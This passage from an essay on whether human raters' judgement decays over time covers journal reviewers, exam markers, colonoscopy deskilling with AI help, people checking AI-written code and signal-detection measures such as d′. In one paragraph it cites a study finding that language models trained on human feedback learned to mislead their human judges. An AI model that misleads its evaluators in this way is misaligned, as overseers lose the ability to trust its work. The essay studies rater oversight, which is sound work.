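Many of these reviewers probably still did research and wrote it up, which is the work they were judging. *Time and experience are no friends of peer review* (Reisz, 2010) describes them as academic clinicians and clinical researchers. Of the 306 who answered Callaham and Tercier's survey, 57 percent practised in a university-run hospital and 62 percent had led a research project with grant funding. So judges can get lower scores over the years even while they still do the work they judge.

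Practice could still matter, because reviewers who had stopped doing research might have declined faster than the rest, and nobody compared the two groups. People can also gradually stop doing the work while keeping the same job title. A commenter on Retraction Watch suspected that senior biologists who no longer use laboratory methods miss faults that a junior colleague would catch at once. The journal could test this by checking which reviewers were still publishing their own studies.

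Callaham thinks the main cause is motivation. Replying to readers of Retraction Watch, he wrote that he still reviewed occasionally but explained his concerns in less detail than before, and that many manuscripts now seemed predictable. A commenter on Davis's article recalled spending hours on each manuscript because early invitations from this same journal felt like an honour, but said that twenty years later reviewing felt like a chore.

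Reviewers who lose enthusiasm could get lower scores without getting worse at telling good papers from bad. The editors score how useful a review is to them and to the authors, and most reviewers say their reviews get shorter with experience. A reviewer who used to explain a fatal flaw in two pages and now does it in three lines may be just as correct but get a lower score. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* cites a study from a 2012 computer vision conference in which authors rated longer reviews as slightly more helpful, although the study couldn't establish whether the longer reviews were better.

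A trial at another medical journal, the *BMJ*, counts against this explanation. As Callaham and Tercier summarise it, the time reviewers said they had spent didn't predict the quality of their reviews. But people are poor at reporting how long things take them, and the trial compared different reviewers rather than following anyone over time. Effort still seems to be the explanation that best fits what the reviewers themselves describe.

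Some of the decline may come from reviews that the named reviewer didn't write. Several Retraction Watch readers said that professors who get too many requests pass some to their students, and Callaham agreed that this happens. The journal asks reviewers to get permission first, but hardly any do.

Age is another possible explanation for the decline. Callaham and Tercier found that people within ten years of finishing their training wrote better reviews, at least before adjusting for other differences, and two earlier studies favoured reviewers under 40. At a radiology journal, scores dropped most at around age 60 but had no clear link with how long people had been reviewing. These studies all compare older people with younger ones, who also trained more recently. In the 14-year study, the rate of decline was unrelated to length of service. Many of its reviewers may also have been in their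 thirties or forties, which is early for much mental decline.

Editors might also have come to expect more over the years. Callaham and McCulloch adjusted for some editors marking harder than others, but a general rise in expectations as research methods improve is harder to adjust for. If that happened, a reviewer who stayed exactly as good would have received lower scores every year, while newly trained recruits would have started high, which is the pattern the study found. AI raters face the same problem as models improve.

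The journal's way of choosing reviewers could bias the result in either direction. Every six months it moves reviewers between three tiers, and it sends most manuscripts to those who score well and respond promptly. Reviewers who get lucky with a few early scores receive more invitations, and their later scores tend to fall back to their usual level, which looks like decline. But the journal also sends less work to reviewers whose scores drop, so it collects fewer reviews from those who are declining most, which could hide some of the decline. Callaham and McCulloch suspected that reviewers decline faster at journals that don't monitor them.

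### What training and mentoring changed

A journal whose reviewers' scores fall may find it hard to choose better reviewers at the start. Callaham and Tercier compared the survey answers of their 306 reviewers with editors' scores for 2,856 reviews over four years. Academic rank, training in how to appraise studies and experience of leading a funded project did not predict better reviews. Reviewers who had assessed grant applications were more likely to write acceptable reviews, which might suggest that experience of judging helps. But those who reviewed for other journals were less likely to write acceptable reviews, before adjustment for other differences.

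Even together, these characteristics barely predicted whether a review would be acceptable. Given one acceptable review and one unacceptable review, the researchers' model would have identified the acceptable one about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This is partly because the journal stops using people who regularly score 1 or 2, so 93 percent of the reviews were acceptable and there was little variation to predict. The survey also recorded only whether people had ever led a project, so it can't show whether recent research experience makes someone a better judge.

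The journal then tried mentoring. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, randomly assigned new reviewers to receive either the usual written guidance or the guidance plus a mentor from among the journal's best reviewers. For each of the newcomer's first three reviews, the mentor reviewed the same manuscript and the two were supposed to discuss it by phone or email. The 24 mentored reviewers averaged 3.5 and the 22 others averaged 3.4. Science News reported that at an earlier stage of the project, mentored reviewers had scored about a point higher in their first year but no higher in their second. The final trial found no advantage even in the first three reviews.

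The trial was too small to rule out a gain of half a point, the size an editor would notice. The mentoring was also light, averaging 2.6 contacts per person. Scores declined over time in both groups, with a slope of −0.55 for the mentored reviewers and −0.23 for the others. Both slopes are many times steeper than the −0.04 in the larger group of reviewers, although Houry and colleagues call them similar. The estimates are very imprecise, but a steep early fall would be consistent with people working hardest on their first few reviews.

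Earlier attempts to improve reviewers at the same journal, including workshops and brief written feedback, had also failed. Callaham told the 2009 conference that feedback had made poor reviewers worse. A self-teaching package at another journal helped reviewers find slightly more errors in manuscripts, but the gain disappeared within six months.

These results suggest that feedback may not keep raters sharp, but the reviewers' feedback was limited. Reviewers at *Annals* see the other reviewers' comments and the editor's decision, so they can compare opinions, usually long after they have stopped thinking about the manuscript. They seldom learn that they missed a real flaw. Callaham and McCulloch recommended deliberate practice, working on specific weaknesses with immediate feedback, but Callaham admitted that he could think of no way for a journal to provide it. A data company could provide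 it more easily, because it can run a program and show the rater the bug.

*Impact of a Mentored Peer-Review Program on the Sponsoring Journal* covers five years of a more recent programme in which doctors in advanced training wrote reviews with a mentor. Those reviews scored higher than the ones by faculty members who had no mentor. When graduates of the programme reviewed alone, they did no better than the faculty. Most of the benefit seems to have ended with the mentoring, which is a reason to test raters without their usual support.

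### Marking old exam papers again

Examination boards have reason to watch for changes in how people mark, which they call "rater drift", because an essay should get the same mark whichever year a student writes it. To detect drift, they can ask this year's markers to score a sample of earlier exam papers, as the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) recommend such a check in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* when a board uses the same question on two occasions.

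Suppose 200 old essays averaged 4.0 out of 6 when first marked, and this year's markers give them an average of 3.8 but rank them in almost the same order. This year's markers are stricter, and the board can correct for that by adding 0.2 to their scores. Now suppose the average is still 4.0, but many of the strong essays have dropped and many of the weak ones have risen. If the original marks were sound, this year's markers are less accurate. The board would miss this if it compared only the averages, and it couldn't fix the problem by adjusting them.

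The choice of old papers to re-mark also matters. In *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) examined how the design of such a check affects its results. If a board re-marked only essays that had earned top marks, their average would fall even if no marker had changed, because some of those essays had been marked too high by chance the first time. Re-marking by new markers also can't show whether any particular marker has changed. That requires the same person to mark the same papers twice, some years apart, preferably without remembering them.

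Most research on drift concerns strictness. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) reviews this work, including a study in which 16 markers of schoolchildren's writing changed in strictness over seven days. In another study, of a clinical skills exam, researchers measured each examiner's strictness and corrected the scores accordingly. The correction helped for a month or two, but after five or six months it was useless or even harmful because the examiners had changed.

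In *A Longitudinal Study of Judge Leniency*, Lunz tracked 57 judges who graded practical exams in histology, the preparation and study of tissue samples, between 1987 and 1996. Lunz rated their severity on a scale from 0 (most lenient) to 100 (most severe). Two judges who each graded 13 rounds of the exam averaged 27 and 64, and both stayed within 20 points of their own average. Others moved steadily from severe to lenient. One judge missed four rounds in a row and came back about as strict as before, so time away doesn't necessarily change a judge's standards. But Lunz measured only strictness, and a judge could stay equally strict while becoming worse at spotting badly prepared slides.

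*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) examines how strict and how consistent markers of a national English-language writing exam were from 2002 to 2014. Both traits varied too much for one year's results to predict an individual marker's next year well. But the markers as a group were steadier when the same people returned than when newcomers replaced many of them. A data company that replaces its raters every year to keep their judgment from decaying might therefore get less consistent ratings.

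Large testing programmes can still be steady overall. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises research by the company's staff, who compared markers' scores with experts' scores for the same answers on school tests in several US states from 2016 to 2018. Mathematics marking barely changed, short English answers got slightly stricter marks, and essay marking became stricter on some qualities and more lenient on others. Together, these changes affected a student's result by less than one point on scales covering more than 400. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but comparing markers with experts is a better check than comparing markers with one another.

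### How much of the change is accuracy

Unlike most researchers, Park estimated strictness and accuracy separately for the same people. When several markers score an essay, a statistical model can infer its likely quality from all their scores. The model then estimates each marker's strictness (where they draw the line between one score and the next) and accuracy (how well they tell one level of quality from another). The accuracy estimate is related to d′.

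The first group was 32 people who marked essays for a teacher certification test in at least six of seven rounds. Some became stricter and others more lenient. Some got better at telling essays apart and others got worse. Across the group, Park found no clear trend in accuracy and at most tiny changes in strictness.

In the second group, 18 people marked high school essays over 12 months. Nearly all of them appeared to become much more accurate in one model, but two others showed no change. Most of the apparent improvement came between August and September, when the average accuracy estimate jumped from 6.4 to 9.5. People don't usually learn that abruptly, so I would attribute the jump to something else, such as a change in the essays or in how well the model fitted the scores. None of the models showed an overall decline.

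This is the best evidence in the exam research that people can go on judging without becoming less accurate, but it has two weaknesses. Park included only people who had marked regularly, so anyone who got worse and left early would be missing. The model also estimates quality from the markers' own scores, so it could miss a decline they all shared.

Park also simulated ten markers to see whether their strictness or their ability to tell essays apart affects accuracy more. Making most of them stricter or more lenient reduced the share of essays placed at the right level from 84 percent to about 82. Doubling their average ability to tell essays apart, from 2 to 4 on the model's scale, raised the share from 62 percent to 84. Strictness matters even less when raters only rank answers, as InstructGPT's labelers did, because a programmer who marks everything down by the same amount still ranks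 the answers the same way. It matters more when the programmer has to decide whether code passes or fails.

It is unclear whether exam markers still perform the task. Few adults write timed school essays, though teachers read and discuss them all year. Park doesn't record what the markers did outside the marking room, and Lunz doesn't record whether the histology judges still prepared slides. In England's national exams, markers from quite different backgrounds were about equally accurate, which is some evidence that people can learn to judge essays without having had a particular career. But *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training* (2020) notes that there is little research on how experience changes markers over time.

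### Search results and translations

People have also judged the output of computers for decades. Since 1992, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run TREC, a series of evaluations in which research teams test their search systems on the same requests. Many of its assessors have been retired intelligence analysts. An assessor typically writes a request for information and then decides which of the returned documents are relevant. Assessors do some searching while preparing the request, so they aren't purely judges.

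Researchers have found that TREC assessors often disagree about individual documents, but that replacing one assessor's judgements with another's usually makes little difference to which systems score higher. These findings don't show whether an assessor's judgement gets worse over time. No known study has had the same assessors judge the same documents again after several years. Such a study would have to distinguish a decline in judgement from a reasonable change of mind, because a document's relevance depends partly on what the assessor wants to know.

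Search-quality raters, who score results for companies such as Google, get more everyday practice than most judges, because they search the web themselves. That practice may not help them recognise bad medical advice. The union survey of US data workers recorded how long respondents had been with their employers, but not their accuracy. The companies don't publish records that would show whether raters judge better or worse after five years than in their first month.

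Professional translators come closest to the programmer in our example. Many now spend much of their time correcting machine translations, and some grade them. Those who only grade can go months without writing a sentence in the target language. Studies of this work mostly measure how fast translators correct a text and how good the result is. To detect decay, researchers would need to test whether a translator who has only graded for five years still notices when the machine drops a "not". No known study has done this. Translation agencies might be able to, if they have kept samples of their translators' work from before machine translation changed their jobs.

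### The records compared

| Judges | Period | Do they still do the work? | Feedback | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical journal reviewers | 14 years | Many probably do | Other reviews and the editor's decision | Usefulness scores fell by 0.04 points a year |
| Histology examiners (Lunz) | 10 years | Not recorded | Not reported | Strictness steady for some, looser for others; accuracy not measured |
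| Markers of a national English exam | 2002 to 2014 | Not reported | Not reported | Individuals' strictness and consistency varied |
| Markers of US school tests (Measurement Incorporated) | 2016 to 2018 | Not reported | Not reported, though the company checked scores against experts' | Small changes in strictness |
| Teacher certification markers (Park) | Seven rounds | Not recorded | Not reported | No clear overall trend in accuracy |
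| High school essay markers (Park) | 12 months | Not recorded | Not reported | Accuracy rose or stayed level, depending on the model |
| TREC assessors | Since 1992 | They do some searching | Varies | Not measured for individuals |
| Search-quality raters | Varies | They search in daily life | Varies by company | Not published |
| Translators who grade machine output | Varies | Some do | Varies | Not measured over years |

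The only judges in the table who decline steadily are those who have to write long explanations, unpaid, for an editor who scores how helpful they are. Exam markers mostly have to give a number, which takes less effort to do properly. If judges get worse because they put in less effort, a company that asks its raters for detailed critiques should expect more decline than one that asks only for rankings. Making the raters write code won't necessarily help, but better pay or more varied work might.

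## Whether checking a machine's work weakens unaided judgement

Most of the exam markers and journal reviewers whom researchers followed for years worked without AI. A rater today may see an AI critique beside every answer and come to depend on it.

Suppose the programmer who grades code has used a critic for a year, then has to grade without it and does badly. They may never have learned how a new library tends to fail, because the critic always pointed it out. They may have lost a skill, such as checking how a function treats time zones. Or they may still be able to find the bug but not be looking hard enough. Effort might come back within a day, but a rater who has lost a skill, or never acquired it, needs training.

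### Searching the bowel with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths called polyps. Some polyps, known as adenomas, can turn into cancer, so doctors try to find and remove them. Software can now draw a box around anything in the live video that resembles a polyp.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that installed AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. As part of a larger trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before installation with those from the AI-free days of the three months after. The share in which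 doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of the AI software. They found no significant loss of skill. The table shows only the six experienced Norwegian doctors, who are most like the Polish doctors.

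| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Unaided examinations, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
| Timing of the later unaided examinations | AI-free days, while doctors still used AI on other days | After doctors had stopped using AI |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp that the doctor judged to be 5 mm or larger |
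| Examinations with a find | 28.4%, then 22.4% | 28.3%, then 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a find after AI with the odds before it, so 1 means no change and a lower number means fewer finds. The two results' intervals overlap, so the results don't necessarily conflict. An odds ratio of 0.8 fits both, and would lower the share of patients in whom a doctor found growths from 28 percent to about 24 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide between two such studies about one time in 14.

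The timing could also explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear some time after doctors stop. If so, it seems more like a habit of waiting for the box than a lost skill. The amount of use also suggests this. The experienced Norwegians did about 180 examinations each with the software, while the Polish doctors averaged about 40 in the period the study counted, excluding the weeks when they were getting used to it. If using AI wore away skill, the Norwegians should have lost at least as much as the Polish doctors.

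Another possible explanation for the Norwegian result is that the experienced doctors paid little attention to the software, and so had no reason to get worse when it was removed. It didn't help them even while it was on, when they found polyps in 26.7 percent of examinations, slightly fewer than before.

The Norwegian measure could also have missed a real loss, because it left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, and the software helps a good deal with small growths. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which the software raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma of 5 mm or less from 26.5 to 33.7 percent. Doctors might come to leave tiny growths to the software and go on finding the larger ones themselves. The Polish figures fit that idea, since doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, after AI arrived as before.

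But AI may not have caused the Polish decline. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations nearly doubled. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37 percent of the patients had come for an examination, so the earlier and later patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

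One figure suggests that the patients did differ. On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which is also below their earlier rate of 28.4 percent without the software. A group of patients with fewer growths would lower both rates. Budzyń and colleagues read the figure differently, and suspect that AI looks good in many trials partly because the doctors in the comparison group use it on other days and have become worse without it. The data can't show which explanation is right.

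A large part of the fall also came from a few doctors who started with very high rates. The five women among the 19 doctors went from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men went from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, and the men's drop was small enough to be chance. Unusually high rates tend to drop back even when nothing else changes. Neither study counted false alarms, such as harmless tissue that doctors took for a polyp, so the results can't show whether the doctors lost ability or changed how strictly they judged.

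Sánchez classes the Polish result as a signal, meaning a finding from a single study or a weak design that still needs testing. Budzyń and two co-authors similarly called it "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to letters about the study. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors with AI may have shifted their attention from spotting polyps to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. On this view, the doctors haven't become worse overall, and the change is dangerous only if nobody maintains the skills they need when the software fails. That seems reasonable for a doctor with several things to do at once, but a rater whose whole job is to find faults has less to shift their attention to.

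Some experiments suggest that people make less effort when they have, or expect, help from AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite one in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was on, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Someone who stops searching the edges of the screen will miss polyps there, even if they can still recognise a polyp as well as before.

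Longer studies are more encouraging but hard to interpret. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura and colleagues followed colonoscopies for three years after AI arrived and found that unaided detection held steady, while the doctors with the best detection kept improving. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. I agree, but doctors gain experience over three years anyway, which could hide a loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. The study included six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced that result.

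### Getting answers from an AI

Researchers can avoid the problem of changing patients by randomly assigning who gets AI help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that did this, with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had a chatbot for the first 12, with the solutions already in its instructions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used it solved 57 percent and skipped 20 percent, while people who had worked alone solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

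Part of that gap probably came from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant with a chatbot could easily pass that test. In the second experiment, they screened everyone beforehand on problems solved without help. The gap shrank to 71 percent against 77, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, former chatbot users skipped more questions than the others and answered 76 percent correctly, compared with 89 percent.

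Missing practice probably accounts for some of the difference between the groups, since the people without a chatbot had just practised on a dozen problems while many of the others had copied answers. Forgetting is not a plausible cause, because people don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. Effort may also account for some of the difference, as participants got the same pay however well they did and could skip problems without penalty. In the first experiment, former chatbot users correctly answered about 71 percent of the problems they attempted, compared with about 83 percent for the others, which could reflect carelessness or lack of practice. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they can't tell whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

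How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61 percent of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65 percent of the test problems without it. Those who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had a chatbot. The groups began with similar ability, but people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn. When a rater reads a machine's critique of a program, a suggestion to check the date handling is more like a hint, and a verdict that the program is wrong is more like an answer.

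Programmers learning something new showed a similar pattern. In an experiment for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to build two features with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Some had an AI assistant that could write the code for them. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. Those with the assistant finished the task about two minutes faster, a difference that could have been due to chance.

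The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which are the closest to what a rater does. People without the assistant had run into more errors while they worked, and the researchers suspect that fixing those errors taught them to debug. The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
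|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% |

People who used the assistant to understand the code did about as well as those who had no assistant. The people who scored lowest had it find and fix their bugs, which is roughly like a rater leaving the checking to a critic. But four people are too few to conclude much from, and those who needed the most help with bugs may already have been the weakest programmers.

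These engineers were learning Trio for the first time, so none of them lost a skill. The result still matters for raters. Someone who left a software job in 2023 has to learn about newer libraries largely from the code they grade, and may learn less if they accept a critic's verdict without working out the reason for it.

### Four weeks of judging the news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested judgement itself, rather than performance of a task such as solving fractions or writing code. In three sessions, two weeks apart, 67 participants decided whether headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Then they judged new items without help.

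Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. When people then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. This is the most relevant result here for raters who use critics, because these people did nothing but judge.

The drop at the end of the last session probably isn't a lasting loss of skill, though. The researchers also tested people at the start of each session, before the chatbot appeared. Those scores had fallen by 6.8 points after four weeks, with a margin of error from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. If people had lost the skill, they should have done about as badly at the start of the last session as at the end. Rani and colleagues think that tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot explains at least part of the larger drop, and that people partly recovered between sessions.

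The decline came almost entirely from people taking fakes to be real. The researchers' fitted trend implies that accuracy on fake items fell by about 26 points over the four weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. If people had only become more trusting, they should also have accepted more of the real items. So they seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, which would lower their d′. However, the estimate for real items is imprecise, so their strictness may also have shifted.

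The study's main weakness is that everybody used the chatbot. Even without a chatbot, boredom might make people worse at judging headlines over a month. The researchers recruited 105 people, of whom 28 dropped out and 10 failed too many attention checks. The items changed from session to session, so a harder set at the end could look like a decline.

The chatbot was also unusually reliable, because the researchers had already removed the six items it got wrong. So participants had good reason to trust it and got little practice at catching its mistakes. When their first answer was wrong, they changed it in 81 percent of the conversations. A critic that sometimes makes obvious errors might keep raters more alert, though its errors would mislead some of them.

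Many participants thought they were learning even as the group's unaided scores fell. Over the month, 18 of the 67 went from doubting the chatbot to believing it had taught them to spot fakes. People whose chatbot asked them guiding questions tended to spot fakes better on their own afterwards, which resembles Liu and colleagues' finding about hints. But Rani and colleagues compared many conversational strategies in a small group, so some would appear to help by chance.

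### Checking code that an AI wrote

Two experiments from 2026 come closer still to the programmer's job. Each tested people in a single session, so neither can show decay, but they do show that people don't judge AI-written code very well even before any decay sets in.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) worked with 86 Python programmers in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result. In one example, a function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given limit. The AI's assertion compared only numbers with different values, so it missed pairs of identical numbers, whose difference is zero.

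The programmers recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the faulty ones, and they felt about equally confident about both. Their hit rate of 49 percent and false-alarm rate of 26 percent give a d′ of about 0.6, compared with about 2.1 for the programmer who rejected 80 of 100 faulty programs and 10 of 100 sound ones. The two tasks differ, and the researchers deliberately chose nontrivial assertions, but people who start with a d′ of 0.6 don't have much ability to lose.

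AI-written explanations didn't help people overall. When an explanation described the assertion badly, people judged less accurately than with a good explanation, yet they were more confident than with no explanation. Poor explanations could therefore lower a rater's accuracy immediately, even if the rater's skill hasn't changed.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, which suggests they usually didn't suspect a problem.

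In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks, but often the extra checking couldn't have exposed the fault. One task involved adding up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would never reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Thinking of that test requires some idea of how billing code goes wrong, which is the sort of knowledge Bainbridge expected people to lose when they only watch.

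People who rated themselves as advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of the hidden faults, compared with 39 percent for intermediate programmers and 17 percent for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. This suggests that a rater needs to know how to program, and that using AI a lot is no substitute. But only seven participants were advanced and only six were beginners. The researchers also didn't ask when participants had last written code unaided, so the result doesn't show whether a good programmer who stopped three years ago would do as well as one who still writes code.

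After the first three tasks, people were shown how they had done, and the share of hidden faults they resolved rose from 28 to 51 percent. They checked about as often as before but chose more revealing tests and more often understood the results. This supports the view that people can improve their judgement through practice at judging, as long as they find out what they missed. Familiarity with the set-up may explain some of the improvement.

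Attention, however, seemed to fade fast. When a hidden fault came right after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, participants resolved 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they resolved one of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If a similar drop occurs more widely, better models will make raters less watchful, because raters will see longer runs of sound work between faults. These raters may still be as able to find faults as before and need only a reason to look for them.

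People's sense of how well they can check work is a poor guide to how well they actually do it. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months, as nearly all of them came to use AI daily. They report that people became less confident that they could prove answers to harder problems were correct. Between 21 and 36 people took part each time, not always the same ones, and there was no comparison group without AI. The result is about confidence, not ability. The programmers in the other two studies were so sure about faulty code that a loss of confidence might even be an improvement.

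### Raters with a critic and raters without one

These studies give little reason to expect a judge-only rater's judgement to get worse if they grade without AI help, because they have no AI verdict to rely on. Such a rater may forget how code fails because they don't write any, but that is a separate problem from relying on AI. The evidence applies to raters who see a critique or a score before they decide. The closest match for them is the false-news study, in which people also judged one finished item after another.

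Doctors who do colonoscopies differ from raters more than they may seem to. They perform the procedure every working day, steering the camera and removing what they find, and the software takes over only part of the searching. If the Polish doctors did get worse, they did so despite constant practice, as the airline pilots may have done with navigation while they went on flying. Having raters write code might therefore do little to protect them from relying on a critic. But daily practice may also have limited the doctors' loss of skill. A rater who never writes code and always sees a critique practises neither the task nor unaided judgement, and none of these studies includes anyone in that position for more than a few weeks.

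Critics could still be worth using even if they weaken programmers' unaided judgement. Suppose the Polish estimate is correct and applies to code. The programmer who caught 65 of 100 faulty programs in the third year would then catch about 56 without help. A critic that raised that number by a quarter would bring it to about 70, which is more than the programmer used to catch alone but less than the 81 a company might have expected. However, the programmer's weakened judgement would make them worse at finding bugs that the critic misses.

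## How to measure whether raters are losing their judgement

A data company usually knows how often its raters agree with one another and what scores they give on average, but neither figure can show whether the raters are getting worse.

### Why agreement and average scores mislead

Suppose two programmers who grade code each reject 80 percent of faulty programs and 10 percent of sound ones, and make their mistakes independently. When half the programs are faulty, they agree on 75 percent of all programs. A few years later, each rejects only 65 percent of faulty programs and still rejects 10 percent of sound ones, but the model writing the programs has improved and only one program in ten is faulty. They now agree on 79 percent of all programs, even though both have become worse at grading. Agreement has risen because they agree more often on sound programs than on faulty ones, and more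 of the programs are now sound.

The raters' overall rejection rate is just as uninformative. It has fallen from 45 percent to 15.5 percent, but it would have fallen to 17 percent even if they had kept their old ability. A manager who doesn't know how many programs are faulty couldn't tell from the rate whether the raters' judgement had declined.

Real raters also tend to miss the same faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) examined answers in ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called "flawless". A second rater working alone marked down only 6 percent of them. When an AI critic had flagged a problem and the second rater could read its critique, the second rater marked down 24 percent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second covers only answers the critic had flagged, and the critiques may have led some raters to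 report faults that weren't there. But part of the difference is probably due to faults that two raters in a row would have missed without the critic.

Agreement between raters can also change when their ability hasn't. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians ranked medical notes written by AI. As the notes improved, a measure of how well the clinicians' rankings matched fell from 0.47–0.57 to 0.38–0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. The study attributes the fall to the notes becoming too similar in quality to rank reliably. AI assistance can instead raise agreement. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that five annotators were more likely to agree unanimously when a model's suggested labels were already on the screen.

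Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that prolonged stress shifts many raters' preferences in the same direction. Averaging across raters wouldn't remove such a shift, or a shared loss of skill. They also point out that available human preference datasets don't reliably identify the rater, and usually omit what the rater had seen before and how long they had been working. Outsiders therefore can't use that data to follow one rater over several years.

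Comparing raters' verdicts with the correct answers is a better test, but the items have to stay equally hard. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), the same people judged a model's work from before and after it was trained on human feedback. Depending on the task, 71 to 90 percent of them made more errors on the later version, although they put in at least as much effort. A company therefore needs to keep some old items in reserve for raters to judge later, as exam boards do when they have old scripts marked again.

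### Separating ability from strictness

The formula for d′ uses a rater's hit rate and false-alarm rate:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here *z* converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve with that percentage of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z* of 50 percent is 0 and *z* of 80 percent is 0.84. Points below the middle are negative, so *z* of 10 percent is −1.28.

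The formula assumes that every program arouses some suspicion in the rater, who rejects a program when that suspicion passes a threshold. Faulty programs arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. Moving the threshold changes both rates but not the distance between the two groups' averages, which is what d′ measures.

| | Faulty programs rejected | Sound programs rejected | *z* of hit rate | *z* of false-alarm rate | d′ |
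|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 0.842 | −1.282 | 2.12 |
| A year later, if more lenient | 70% | 5% | 0.524 | −1.645 | 2.17 |
| A year later, if ability has decayed | 65% | 10% | 0.385 | −1.282 | 1.67 |

The programmer in the second row misses ten more bugs in every hundred, but may only need to be told to reject more readily. Telling the programmer in the third row to do the same would just produce more false alarms.

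The formula assumes that suspicion varies as much among sound programs as among faulty ones. If it doesn't, d′ can shift a little when only strictness has changed, and Gan and Gan recommend a version that allows for unequal variation.

Under the same assumptions, a rater with a d′ of 2.12 would prefer a sound program to a faulty one in 93 percent of pairs, and a rater with a d′ of 1.67 would do so in 88 percent.

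### How many programs a test needs

Luck affects every test score. A standard approximation for the error in d′ is

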